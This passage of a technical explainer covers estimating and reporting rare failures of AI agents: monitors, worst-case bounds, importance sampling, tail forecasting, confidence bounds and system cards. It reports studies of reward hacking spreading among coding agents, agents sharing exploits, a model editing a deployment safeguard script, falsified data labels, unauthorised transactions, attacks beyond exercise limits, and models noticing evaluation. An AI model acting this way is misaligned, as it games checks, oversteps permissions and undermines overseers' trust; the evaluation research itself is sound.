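4. If this probability is below a threshold θ, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt so that it can reconsider.

The researchers tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They learned each chain from 30 runs:

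| Intervention | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

With the strictest threshold, stopping the agent prevented most unsafe runs, but at least 86% of runs ended with neither a violation nor a completed task. Warnings preserved most of the agent's usefulness, but about one run in seven was still unsafe.

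In a driving simulator, the monitor warned before every violation in the seven scenarios tested. With θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives. Its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, and the shortest would be useless to a driver. The false-alarm rate was 75% with θ = 0.5 and 100% with θ = 0.7.

These results are useful evidence about the monitor, but they do not come with a guarantee. Estimating the probabilities to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would have taken between 530 and about 100,000 runs per household task, and between 185 and 1,016 per driving scenario.

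Probability estimates are especially unreliable for rare transitions. For the household tasks, the software adds one imaginary observation to every transition that the expert considers possible. If the agent has left a state 30 times and three next states are possible, a transition that never occurred gets a probability of 1/33, or about 3%, even if its true probability is one in a billion. For driving, the software adds nothing, so a transition that never occurred gets probability zero and the monitor treats it as impossible.

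A learned chain also leaves out anything the expert's conditions do not record. If no condition mentions knives, the chain cannot predict an accident with one. An agent that has failed to open a door ten times may behave differently from one that has just arrived, but the chain treats them alike unless a condition records the failures. More runs would not correct these errors. Since the runs were recorded without interventions, they may not show how the agent behaves after a warning.

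### Combining imperfect detectors

The monitors described so far observe the relevant facts correctly. In practice, a monitor may have to rely on a detector that sometimes fails, such as a classifier that looks for personal data in a file. A natural response is to use two detectors. If each misses 1% of cases and their misses are independent, both miss a given case with probability 0.01², or 1 in 10,000.

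If the detectors' misses aren't independent, this calculation can be wrong by a factor of 100. When both detectors miss the same cases, the combined miss rate is still 1%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues give the example of running the same redaction tool twice on one file. Personal data that the tool overlooks the first time will still be there after the second run. In general, if two detectors have miss rates p and q, the probability that both miss can be as high as the smaller of p and q.

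Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound on the risk that holds however the errors depend on each other. In their main example, an agent redacts file A, combines it with file B and sends the result to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B is sensitive with probability 0.2, and the redaction fails with probability 0.1. Sensitive data leaks if A is sensitive and the redaction fails, or if B is sensitive.

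If the three events are independent, the first route has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total probability of a leak is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. In the worst case, the redaction fails only when A is sensitive, which raises the probability of the first route to 0.1. If the first route also never coincides with B being sensitive, the two probabilities add up to 0.3. A monitor that blocks transfers with a risk of 30% or more would allow this one under independence but block it under the worst case.

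If a leak requires several failures at once, the worst kind of dependence makes them occur together. When any one failure is enough, more runs are spoiled if the failures occur in different runs.

The result also depends on when the monitor applies its threshold. Suppose an agent's message to an outside service draws on two earlier messages, which a classifier considers confidential with probabilities 0.45 and 0.25. A monitor that checks each probability against a threshold of 0.5 would allow the message. But the probability that at least one is confidential is 0.59 if the two are independent and can be as high as 0.7, so a monitor that combines the probabilities first would block it.

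An exact worst-case calculation has to consider all 2ⁿ combinations of n yes-or-no facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster method that tracks only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts. Every real pattern of dependence satisfies the constraints on these probabilities, so the result may be above the true worst case but is never below it. This approach is called distributionally robust because the bound holds for every joint distribution that fits the known error rates.

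The tests of the fast method used recorded runs of agents, and only cases small enough for the exact calculation. The method blocked every action whose worst-case risk was above the threshold, and at least 98% of the actions it blocked were above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, a simulation that assumed independence blocked only 60% of the risky actions in one set of runs. Most of this shortfall seems to have come from how the simulation chose error rates, rather than from assuming independence. It drew each rate at random from a range of plausible values, and when it used the top of each range instead, it blocked 95.8%.

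The researchers generated the error rates at random and counted an action as risky if its calculated worst-case risk was too high. The test therefore shows that the fast method calculates the bound accurately, but not how many real leaks the monitor would prevent.

The bound also depends on each detector's error rate, which engineers estimate from tests with known answers. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers cannot change these rates. If an attacker can write text that the classifier reliably misses, a miss rate measured on ordinary files is a poor estimate of the rate on the attacker's files.

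On long runs, the bound tends to become too high to be useful. If an agent merges 100 files, each with a 1% chance of containing sensitive data, the worst-case probability that the result is sensitive is 100%, compared with 63% if the files are independent. The monitor would have to block the transfer unless the engineers know enough about how the errors depend on each other to justify a lower bound.

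## Rare failures and the scale of deployment

The more often an imperfect system runs, the more likely it is to fail at least once. If each run fails independently with probability ε, all n runs succeed with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

When ε is small, this depends almost entirely on nε, the expected number of failures.

| Expected number of failures, nε | Probability of at least one failure |
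|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

When nε is well below one, it is also a good approximation of the probability of at least one failure, but at nε = 1 it is not. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this approximation for a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and gets a daily probability of 1 instead of 63%. Such a model gives one harmful answer per day on average, but 37% of days have none, 37% have exactly one and 26% have two or more.

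If ε is zero, the formula gives zero for every n, so adding runs never makes a failure more likely. The probability of at least one failure is zero even over an infinite sequence of runs. If ε is positive and stays constant, a system that keeps running almost surely fails at some point, like the earlier agent with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per step.

The failure rate may also fall as developers fix problems. Suppose a service handles a million runs a month, starts with ε at one in a million, and halves ε every month. The expected number of failures over all time is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, and the service has about a 14% chance of never failing. If ε instead falls to 1/k of its starting value in month k, the expected number of failures is about 5.4 in the first ten years and grows without limit. By the summability test, the service almost surely fails infinitely often. Growth in use can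 cancel an improvement. If runs double every month while ε halves, the expected number of failures stays at one a month.

### Asking the same question many times

A language model that samples from its full distribution can give any harmful answer. Angell and colleagues measured how probable such answers are for 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, such as how to write a deceptive email that gets people to reveal their banking details. The requests contained no jailbreaks. Five small open models with safety training each gave one greedy answer per request and then 10,000 sampled ones. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

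| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of answers per request also affected which model looked safer. With few answers, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 answers it had responded harmfully to more.

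Suppose, for example, that model A always answers 2% of requests harmfully and always answers the rest safely, while model B answers every request harmfully with probability 1/1,000. In a test with one answer per request, B is safer because it fails on 0.1% of requests, compared with 2% for A. But A is safer against people who keep asking. With 10,000 answers per request, it still fails on 2% of requests, while B gives at least one harmful answer to nearly all of them.

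With so many answers, small errors by the judge matter too. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests with no harmful answers would still count as failures. For Olmo-3-7B, 17.9% of requests had a flagged answer, so if such errors were equally likely for all of that model's answers, their rate could not be much above 1 in 50,000. The judge may make more errors on other models.

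*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* (2026) points out that agents, like people, retry requests, and that rare failures accumulate over repeated attempts. An agent that repeats a step until it works samples a new answer each time.

### Importance sampling

Measuring rare failures by direct sampling takes many samples. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times on average, a batch of 500 answers contains no harmful ones 95% of the time. Importance sampling instead draws answers from a second model, the proposal, which gives harmful answers more often, and then corrects for the difference between the two models.

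Let p(x) be the probability that the target model gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the proposal does. Each harmful answer in the batch counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure, and the estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of answers in the batch. The estimate is right on average because each harmful answer x appears with probability q(x) and has weight p(x)/q(x), so its average contribution is p(x).

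Suppose the proposal makes every harmful answer 1,000 times as likely, so that 10% of its answers are harmful. A batch of 500 then contains about 50 harmful answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000.

For their proposal, Angell and colleagues used an altered copy of the target model that gives harmful answers more readily. They matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers and could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. They could not check much smaller estimates, because their direct measurements used only 10,000 answers per request. The method also needs access to the model's weights.

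Importance sampling can give a misleading estimate if the proposal makes only some kinds of failure more common. Suppose half of the target's failures are of a kind that the proposal leaves as rare as before. About 39 batches in 40 will contain none of them, and the estimate will be about half the true value. In the remaining batch, one such failure has a weight of 1 instead of 1/1,000, which makes the estimate about 20 times too high. The average over all batches is still correct, but an evaluator usually has only one batch.

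A commenter on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* made a similar objection to a related method, which measures failures in altered models and extrapolates back to the original. If the alterations make one insult more common but not another, the extrapolation misses the second.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) combines extrapolation with importance sampling. In its main example, a fine-tuned model has to write code that compares two secret tokens without revealing anything about them through the code's running time. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test. Two thousand runs usually contain no failure, and measuring the failure rates before and after fine-tuning took a few hundred thousand runs.

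The method measures the failure in a version of the model where it is common. Along the path from this version back to the real model, the logarithm of the failure rate is often nearly a straight line. Its slope at the measured point equals the average rate at which the log-probabilities of failing outputs change along the path. One batch of failures therefore gives both the rate and the slope.

With about 1,000 labelled runs, the method estimated failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation on short expressions, whose failures all take the same form. On longer pieces of code, which can fail in several ways, extrapolation did better and importance sampling was sometimes far off, as expected from the objection about missing kinds of failure.

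Engineers can also use importance sampling for physical systems, where failures often come from unusual starting conditions. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article by DNV, which certifies ships and industrial systems, describes three steps: find the conditions in which the system tends to fail, test those more often, and calculate an upper bound on the failure probability in normal operation.

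Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, provide the mathematics. They draw a share α of the test cases from the dangerous region and the rest from normal operation, which keeps every weight at or below 1/(1 − α). Let m be the average weighted failure over N test cases, and V its sample variance. With confidence 1 − β, the true failure probability is then at most

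m + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)(1 − α)).

For a simulated drone that had to stay within a range of heights, a million test cases gave a bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for ordinary sampling. The true probability was about 0.0137.

A failure in more than 1% of runs is not very rare, and the formula becomes less useful for smaller probabilities. With this experiment's settings (α = 0.15 and β = 10⁻⁶), the last term alone is about 1 in 25,000 for a million simulations, so that many simulations could never certify a failure probability of one in a million. DNV also stresses that such a bound holds only if the simulator resembles the real system and the assumed operating conditions are right.

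### Rarer events, and how to score the estimates

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses methods from statistical physics to find unusually hard-to-read texts in the output of a small model trained on children's stories. The procedure repeatedly cuts a text short, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours hard-to-read texts. Reweighting then gives the probability of such texts under normal sampling.

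With the same budget of about 400 million tokens, this method found texts orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling did. The smallest estimates are rough, since doubling the number of steps changed some of them by nearly 100%. The basic method needs only the model's outputs, not its weights. Some of the texts it found repeat one syllable dozens of times, and the model gives them a surprisingly high probability. Someone writing test cases by hand would probably not think of them.

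The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that a search for failing inputs may miss the dangerous ones because there are so many possible inputs. It therefore favours methods that estimate the probability of a failure without having to find an input that causes it.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a method that works on a model's internal activations. It splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a failure has to pass six stages, and one in ten of the cases that reach each stage pass it, the failure's probability is one in a million, but each 1-in-10 step is easy to measure.

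Comparing such methods requires a score for estimates of tiny probabilities. Squared error is a poor choice. If the true probability is q, an estimate of 10q has a squared error of 81q², while an estimate of zero has one of only q². A method that always returned zero would do well. The squared difference of the logarithms treats 10q and q/10 alike, but is infinite for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu instead give an estimate p the loss

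∫ (t − q)(t + s)⁻ᵃ dt, with t running from q to p.

The small positive number s keeps the loss finite at p = 0, and a sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. If s is negligible, the losses at p = q/10 and p = 10q are equal when a = 1.5, but when a = 2 the loss at p = q/10 is almost five times the loss at p = 10q. For every a, the loss is smallest when p = q.

Parulekar and Liu tested several methods on small transformers. The true probabilities, computed from about 4.3 billion samples, ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. Methods that search for failing inputs often returned zero. With a = 1.5, the new method did better than an older activation-based one on two of the three models and matched it on the third. With a = 2, the older method did better because it tends to overestimate. If a missed failure is worse than a false alarm, as is often the case in safety work, the less accurate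 method may be the better choice.

### Forecasting from a small test

A deployed model also receives requests that nobody has tested, and small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to make it more effective. For one request, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

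Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast the risk from untested requests. If request i leads to a harmful answer with probability pᵢ, and the model answers each of n requests once, the probability of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Much of this risk often comes from a few requests with unusually high pᵢ, which a small test set may not contain. The method therefore extrapolates from the highest values in the test set:

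1. Estimate p for every request in the test set, including those that produced no harmful answer.
2. Turn each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large or small values, suggests that the points lie close to a straight line.
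4. Extend the line to the score that one request in n exceeds, and turn this score back into a probability.

Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests has p = 10⁻⁸ and the most dangerous of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. With a straight line, the exponent halves with every tenfold increase in the number of requests, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 requests and 10⁻¹ for 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024 and their base models, using requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer per substance, so other harmful answers did not count.

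The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. Since 72% of the errors were at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have averaged at least 3.5. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

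Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts with their own estimates. They used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so many requests in the larger group had near copies in the smaller one.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method of Jones and colleagues on real prompts marked as toxic, with p as the probability that the answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one of the worse cases, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for 2,050 others.

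Such errors occur when deployment includes a rare, dangerous kind of request that the test set lacks. In another of their experiments, 0.32% of requests were of this kind. At that rate, a test with 44 requests has an 87% chance of containing none, and a deployment with 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary requests. If no kind of request is missing and the scores follow a line, the forecast tends to be too high instead, because chance variation in the top ten scores makes the fitted line too steep.

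Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself so that its highest scores follow the line. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. They warn that such training can make the score less meaningful, since a model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer.

### When failures are not independent

If failures depend on each other, the expected number of failures in n runs is still nε, but the probability of at least one can lie anywhere between ε and the smaller of nε and 1. Suppose a million copies of an agent read the same web page, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that the page misleads them all. The expected number of failures is one, as it would be if the agents failed independently, but almost always none of them fail, and otherwise all million fail together.

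Agents can also cause each other to fail, which raises ε itself. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past a test, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it.

In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Every network included one agent planted to cheat and 64 planted to be honest. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one of the two problems, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. At 30%, about 57 of the other 191 agents in a network cheated, whereas about four would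 have if each had cheated independently with probability 2%.

An agent may cheat for the same reason as its neighbours, so the comparison between neighbours alone does not prove contagion. Other experiments in the paper changed only what the agents saw. Adding one accepted cheat to a shared record raised the share of cheaters from 44% to 96% for the model used in the networks, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest agents helped more, keeping the share of cheaters in the networks at 12% instead of 30%.

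The strength of the effect varied widely. On the other network problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments show that a failure rate measured on single agents can be badly wrong for the same agents in a group. They do not establish how much a one-in-a-million failure would spread, because the cheating was far from rare and the task was unusual in that honest work always failed a test.

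Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. If R is below one, each original failure leads to an average of 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) failures, including itself, which is two for R = 0.5 and ten for R = 0.9. If R is one or more, only the size of the network limits the expected number.

Failures have also spread between agents outside Vaid's experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that shared a library of accepted proofs. One agent found a flaw in the automatic checker, and its false proofs went into the library, where other agents found them while looking for good techniques.

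The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which OpenAI agents exchanged exploits on a message board. It cautions that it is unclear how strong the spread was, because an agent would probably find the board only if it was already looking for ways to cheat.

### What makes a rare failure matter

Suppose a model gives a billion answers a day and one in a million is rude. Users receive about 1,000 rude answers a day, which is unpleasant but does little lasting harm. If an agent deleted a company's database at the same rate over as many runs, it would delete about 1,000 databases a day, and hardly anyone would use it. When harms add up, a developer can estimate the total by multiplying the expected number of failures by the harm each one does.

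That calculation is less useful when a failure is irreversible and ends the whole deployment or worse. The probability of even one such failure then matters more than the average number. Lowering ε after the first failure is too late, and asymptotic safety has the same weakness.

A developer can also limit exposure by releasing a system to a few users first. This reduces the number of early failures, but the developer may learn little about them. If ε is one in a million, a trial of 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of showing no failures. A small trial may also miss failures that appear only when many agents interact.

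The average failure rate for ordinary users is a poor guide to the risk from someone who wants the system to fail. Such a person needs only one success, can choose the request, and can keep trying after each refusal. For the request that Phi-4 answered harmfully about once in a million times, an attacker would need about 745,000 tries for an even chance of success, but only four with the worst rewording. A limit of 100 tries per user would make the original request almost useless to an attacker, but would hardly affect someone who had found the rewording.

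## How an evaluation should state what it found

A developer who tests an agent 3,000 times and sees no violation can truthfully report "no violations in 3,000 runs". The claims that the agent does not break the rule and that it cannot break the rule are stronger and need other evidence.

### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every run of a stated model is safe | A proof, or a complete search of the model for a path to a bad state | The real system does something that the model leaves out |
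| The stated model is safe with probability one | A proof that the failing runs have a total probability of zero | The same, and failing runs may exist even in the model |
| The failure probability is at most ε, with 95% confidence | Independent test runs on inputs from a stated distribution, and a reliable way to recognise failures | Failures at any rate up to ε, or at a higher rate on other inputs |
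| There were k failures in n runs | A complete record of the runs | Anything, on the next run |

A proof about a model applies to the deployed system only as far as the model fits it. A count of failures comes from the real system but covers only past runs, so predicting failures in future runs requires a statistical argument and the assumption that those runs will resemble the tested ones.

A report should name which of the first two claims the developer proved, because the two can differ if the specification has a liveness part or the state is continuous.

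Findings are often reworded as stronger claims. An evaluator might record no failures in 3,000 runs, which a summary table gives as "failure rate: 0%" without the number of runs. A product page then says that the agent "does not delete databases", and a customer takes this to mean that it can't. A theorem's wording can also be carried over to a product. For example, InferenceGuard's proof is about an exactly optimal policy, but the phrase "almost surely safe" was also used for a search that sometimes went over budget.

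OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that a failure rate of zero in one test may not carry over to another. OpenAI gave its models some of the hardest exercises from a hacking benchmark and planted a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure that the models were not supposed to attack. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on this infrastructure in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. But in a different test, the UK AI Security Institute simulated difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of limitations to say that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

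### The rule of three

The 95% upper bound is the failure probability p at which n independent runs have a 5% chance of all succeeding. For any larger p, a test without failures would be even less likely. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the "rule of three". For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln 0.01 ≈ −4.6.

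| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure probability | Failures per day that the bound allows at a million runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound is not an estimate, and the true failure probability may be far lower.

The 95% confidence level describes the method, which gives a bound below the true failure probability in at most 5% of tests. It is not the probability that this particular agent meets the bound, which would also depend on what the evaluator knew beforehand.

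An agent with a failure probability of 0.1% passes 3,000 runs without a failure about 5% of the time. Suppose its developer tests it in batches of 3,000, changes something after every batch with a failure, and stops at the first clean batch. Even if none of the changes has any effect, the chance of a clean batch among the first 14 is 51%. A report that mentions only the last batch would state with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.1%, and that confidence level would be wrong. The developer should report the earlier batches too.

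If a test has k failures in n runs, the upper bound on the failure probability is the value p at which k or fewer failures have a 5% chance of occurring. This is about 4.7/n for one failure and 6.3/n for two.

### Twelve unfinished runs

Suppose that 12 of the 3,000 runs reached the step limit before the agent finished its task. None of them had violated the rule by then. The bound depends on how the evaluator counts them:

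| Treatment of the 12 runs | Count | 95% upper bound | Allowed per day at a million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 of 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| Left out | 0 of 2,988 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| Failures | 12 of 3,000 | 0.65% | 6,500 |

Counting the 12 runs as safe is correct if the specification is "no violation within the step limit" and the deployed agent has the same limit, because all 12 satisfy that specification. If the deployed agent has a higher limit or none, a monitor would label these runs "undecided", since each might have broken the rule later.

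Counting the 12 unfinished runs as failures is correct if the specification is "finishes the task without a violation". It also gives a cautious bound for an agent without a limit. At most 12 of the 3,000 runs would have ended in a violation, so 0.65% is a valid upper bound on the violation rate. The evaluator can often get a tighter bound by letting the same 12 runs continue. If all of them finish safely, the bound under the longer limit is 0.1%. Twelve new runs would not be a valid substitute, because most of them would be shorter than the unfinished runs.

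Leaving out the unfinished runs is the worst choice, although it hardly changes the number. It assumes that these runs are as safe as the others, when they may well be the ones in which the agent got into trouble. A reader who sees only "0 of 2,988" would also not know that any runs were left out.

A truthful summary could read: "We ran the agent 3,000 times, for at most 200 steps each, on tasks drawn at random from last month's requests. No run deleted data. Twelve runs reached the step limit. With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of such runs delete data within 200 steps, and at most 0.65% either delete data or fail to finish."

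### What the report has to state

Even this summary leaves out some of what a reader needs. A full report should give the following:

- Unit of exposure: If each of the 3,000 runs had 50 steps, the developer could also report no violations in 150,000 steps, with a bound of 1 in 50,000 per step. That sounds 50 times safer, but it allows the same number of violations per run.
- Time horizon: A test with a limit of 200 steps provides no direct evidence about step 201. Some failures need time to develop, for example because the agent's memory has to fill up first.
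- Input distribution: A failure rate on difficult requests can be far from the rate in ordinary use, and either can be the right one to measure. OpenAI warns that the error rates on its challenging prompts do not represent average traffic.
- Sampling settings and safeguards: Temperature, truncation and reasoning effort can all change the failure rate, and so can the software around the model. In OpenAI's tests of office work, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of cases, but in only 7.4% when its instructions told it when to ask the user for approval. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model that Anthropic releases with two levels of safeguards, so a rate for one need not hold for the other.
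- Retries: An agent that may try three times has three chances to succeed and three chances to do harm. The report should state whether a run includes all of its retries and whether the evaluator repeated any runs.
- Treatment of unfinished runs: In the example, it changes the bound by a factor of more than six.
- Dependence: Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 100 tasks with 30 runs each. If the task alone determines whether the agent fails, the test contains only 100 independent observations, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%.
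- Severity: *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most do little harm and a few are catastrophic. A small sample of failures may then contain none of the worst kind.
- The failing runs themselves: With the records, readers can check whether the judge was right and whether several failures had the same cause. They may also find that a failure was worse than its label.

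An evaluation should separately report the fraction of violations its automatic judge recognises. If the judge recognises only half, a test of n runs with no flagged violations supports an upper bound of 6/n on the violation rate, twice the usual 3/n.

### Reliability metrics

Most benchmarks for agents report a single success rate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve further metrics, which they group into four dimensions:

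| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, a similar mix of actions, a similar order of actions and similar costs |
| Robustness | How much of its success rate the agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats change and when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
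| Safety | How many tasks involve no violation, and how severe the violations are |

The metric for consistent outcomes is the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks, where p̂ is the share of successful runs on a task. With five runs per task, an agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds every time or fails every time, 0.36 if four of the five runs agree, and 0.04 if three do. The metric therefore measures consistency separately from ability, but it overstates consistency when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds half the time at random should score 0, but five runs cannot split evenly, and its average score is 0.2.

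Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, running each task five times. They left out the airline benchmark's other 24 tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. Over these two years, reliability improved much less than accuracy. The newest models broke rules markedly less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

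The safety score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times the average severity of violations, where a minor violation counts as 0.25, a moderate one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a serious violation in 1%. A serious violation counts only as much as four minor ones, which is too little if the serious one is a leak of customers' data. Rabanser and colleagues report probability and severity separately, which is more informative than reporting only their product. They also keep safety out of the overall reliability score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

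These metrics were not designed to detect rare failures and cannot do so reliably. The airline tasks give 130 runs per model, so even a perfect record would support an upper bound of only 2.3% on the failure rate, and the bound would be weaker if runs of the same task tend to fail together. The researchers used an AI judge to determine what counted as a violation. They set the temperature to zero for models that allow it to be adjusted, and note that this may overestimate the reliability of agents that work best at a higher temperature.

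Two other common scores summarise repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k do. Suppose agent A succeeds on every task with probability 90%, while agent B always succeeds on 90% of tasks and never on the rest:

| | One attempt | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| Agent B | 90% | 90% | 90% |

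Pass@k is appropriate if someone can check the attempts and keep the best one, as with code that has to pass a test. Pass^k is better when every attempt has consequences, as with an agent that issues refunds, because a later correct refund doesn't undo earlier wrong ones.

### System cards

When developers release a new model, they publish a system card describing its safety tests. The Astra card applies the idea behind pass^k to attacks. In its multi-turn jailbreak tests, a model passes only if it withstands all n attempts. In a test of malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files, the estimated probability of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts, averaged over scenarios, was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An average of 8.5% could mean that each attempt has about a 0.6% chance of success in every scenario, or that the first attempt succeeds in 8.5% of scenarios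 and no attempt succeeds in the others. The card also plots the results for one and ten attempts, which helps distinguish these cases.

For some rarer behaviours, the card gives counts. The last column of the table adds 95% upper bounds, assuming that the runs are independent:

| Test of Astra | Count | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously misaligned actions in simulated coding work (severity 3 or higher) | 34 of 54,218 | 0.083% |
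| Actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan (severity 4) | 0 of 54,218 | 0.0055% |
| Falsified data labels in simulated research | 17 of 10,000 | 0.25% |
| The same, with the harm explained in the prompt | 0 of 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Attacks outside a hacking exercise, internet ruled out | 2 of 500 | 1.3% |

Readers can calculate bounds on the failure rate from the number of failures and runs, but not from a percentage alone. For example, in the card's table of office tests, Astra's rate of destructive actions is 0.0%. If there were no destructive actions, the upper bound on the true rate would be 3% after 100 runs and 0.03% after 10,000. The 0.0% could also be a small positive rate that was rounded to zero.

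For the coding work, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own employees, cut each conversation off at a certain point, and had the model write the next turn, so the unit is one turn. If every turn carried the same risk, a session of 20 turns would produce about 20 times as many flags as a single turn, or about one per 80 sessions. The card also describes four of the flagged runs. In one, a safeguard allowed deployments only from the main branch, and Astra changed the deployment script to make an exception. Readers can use such a description to judge whether "severity 3" is a fair label.

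No confidence bound accounts for the possibility that a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. The safety organisation Apollo Research, which ran the tests with data labels, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

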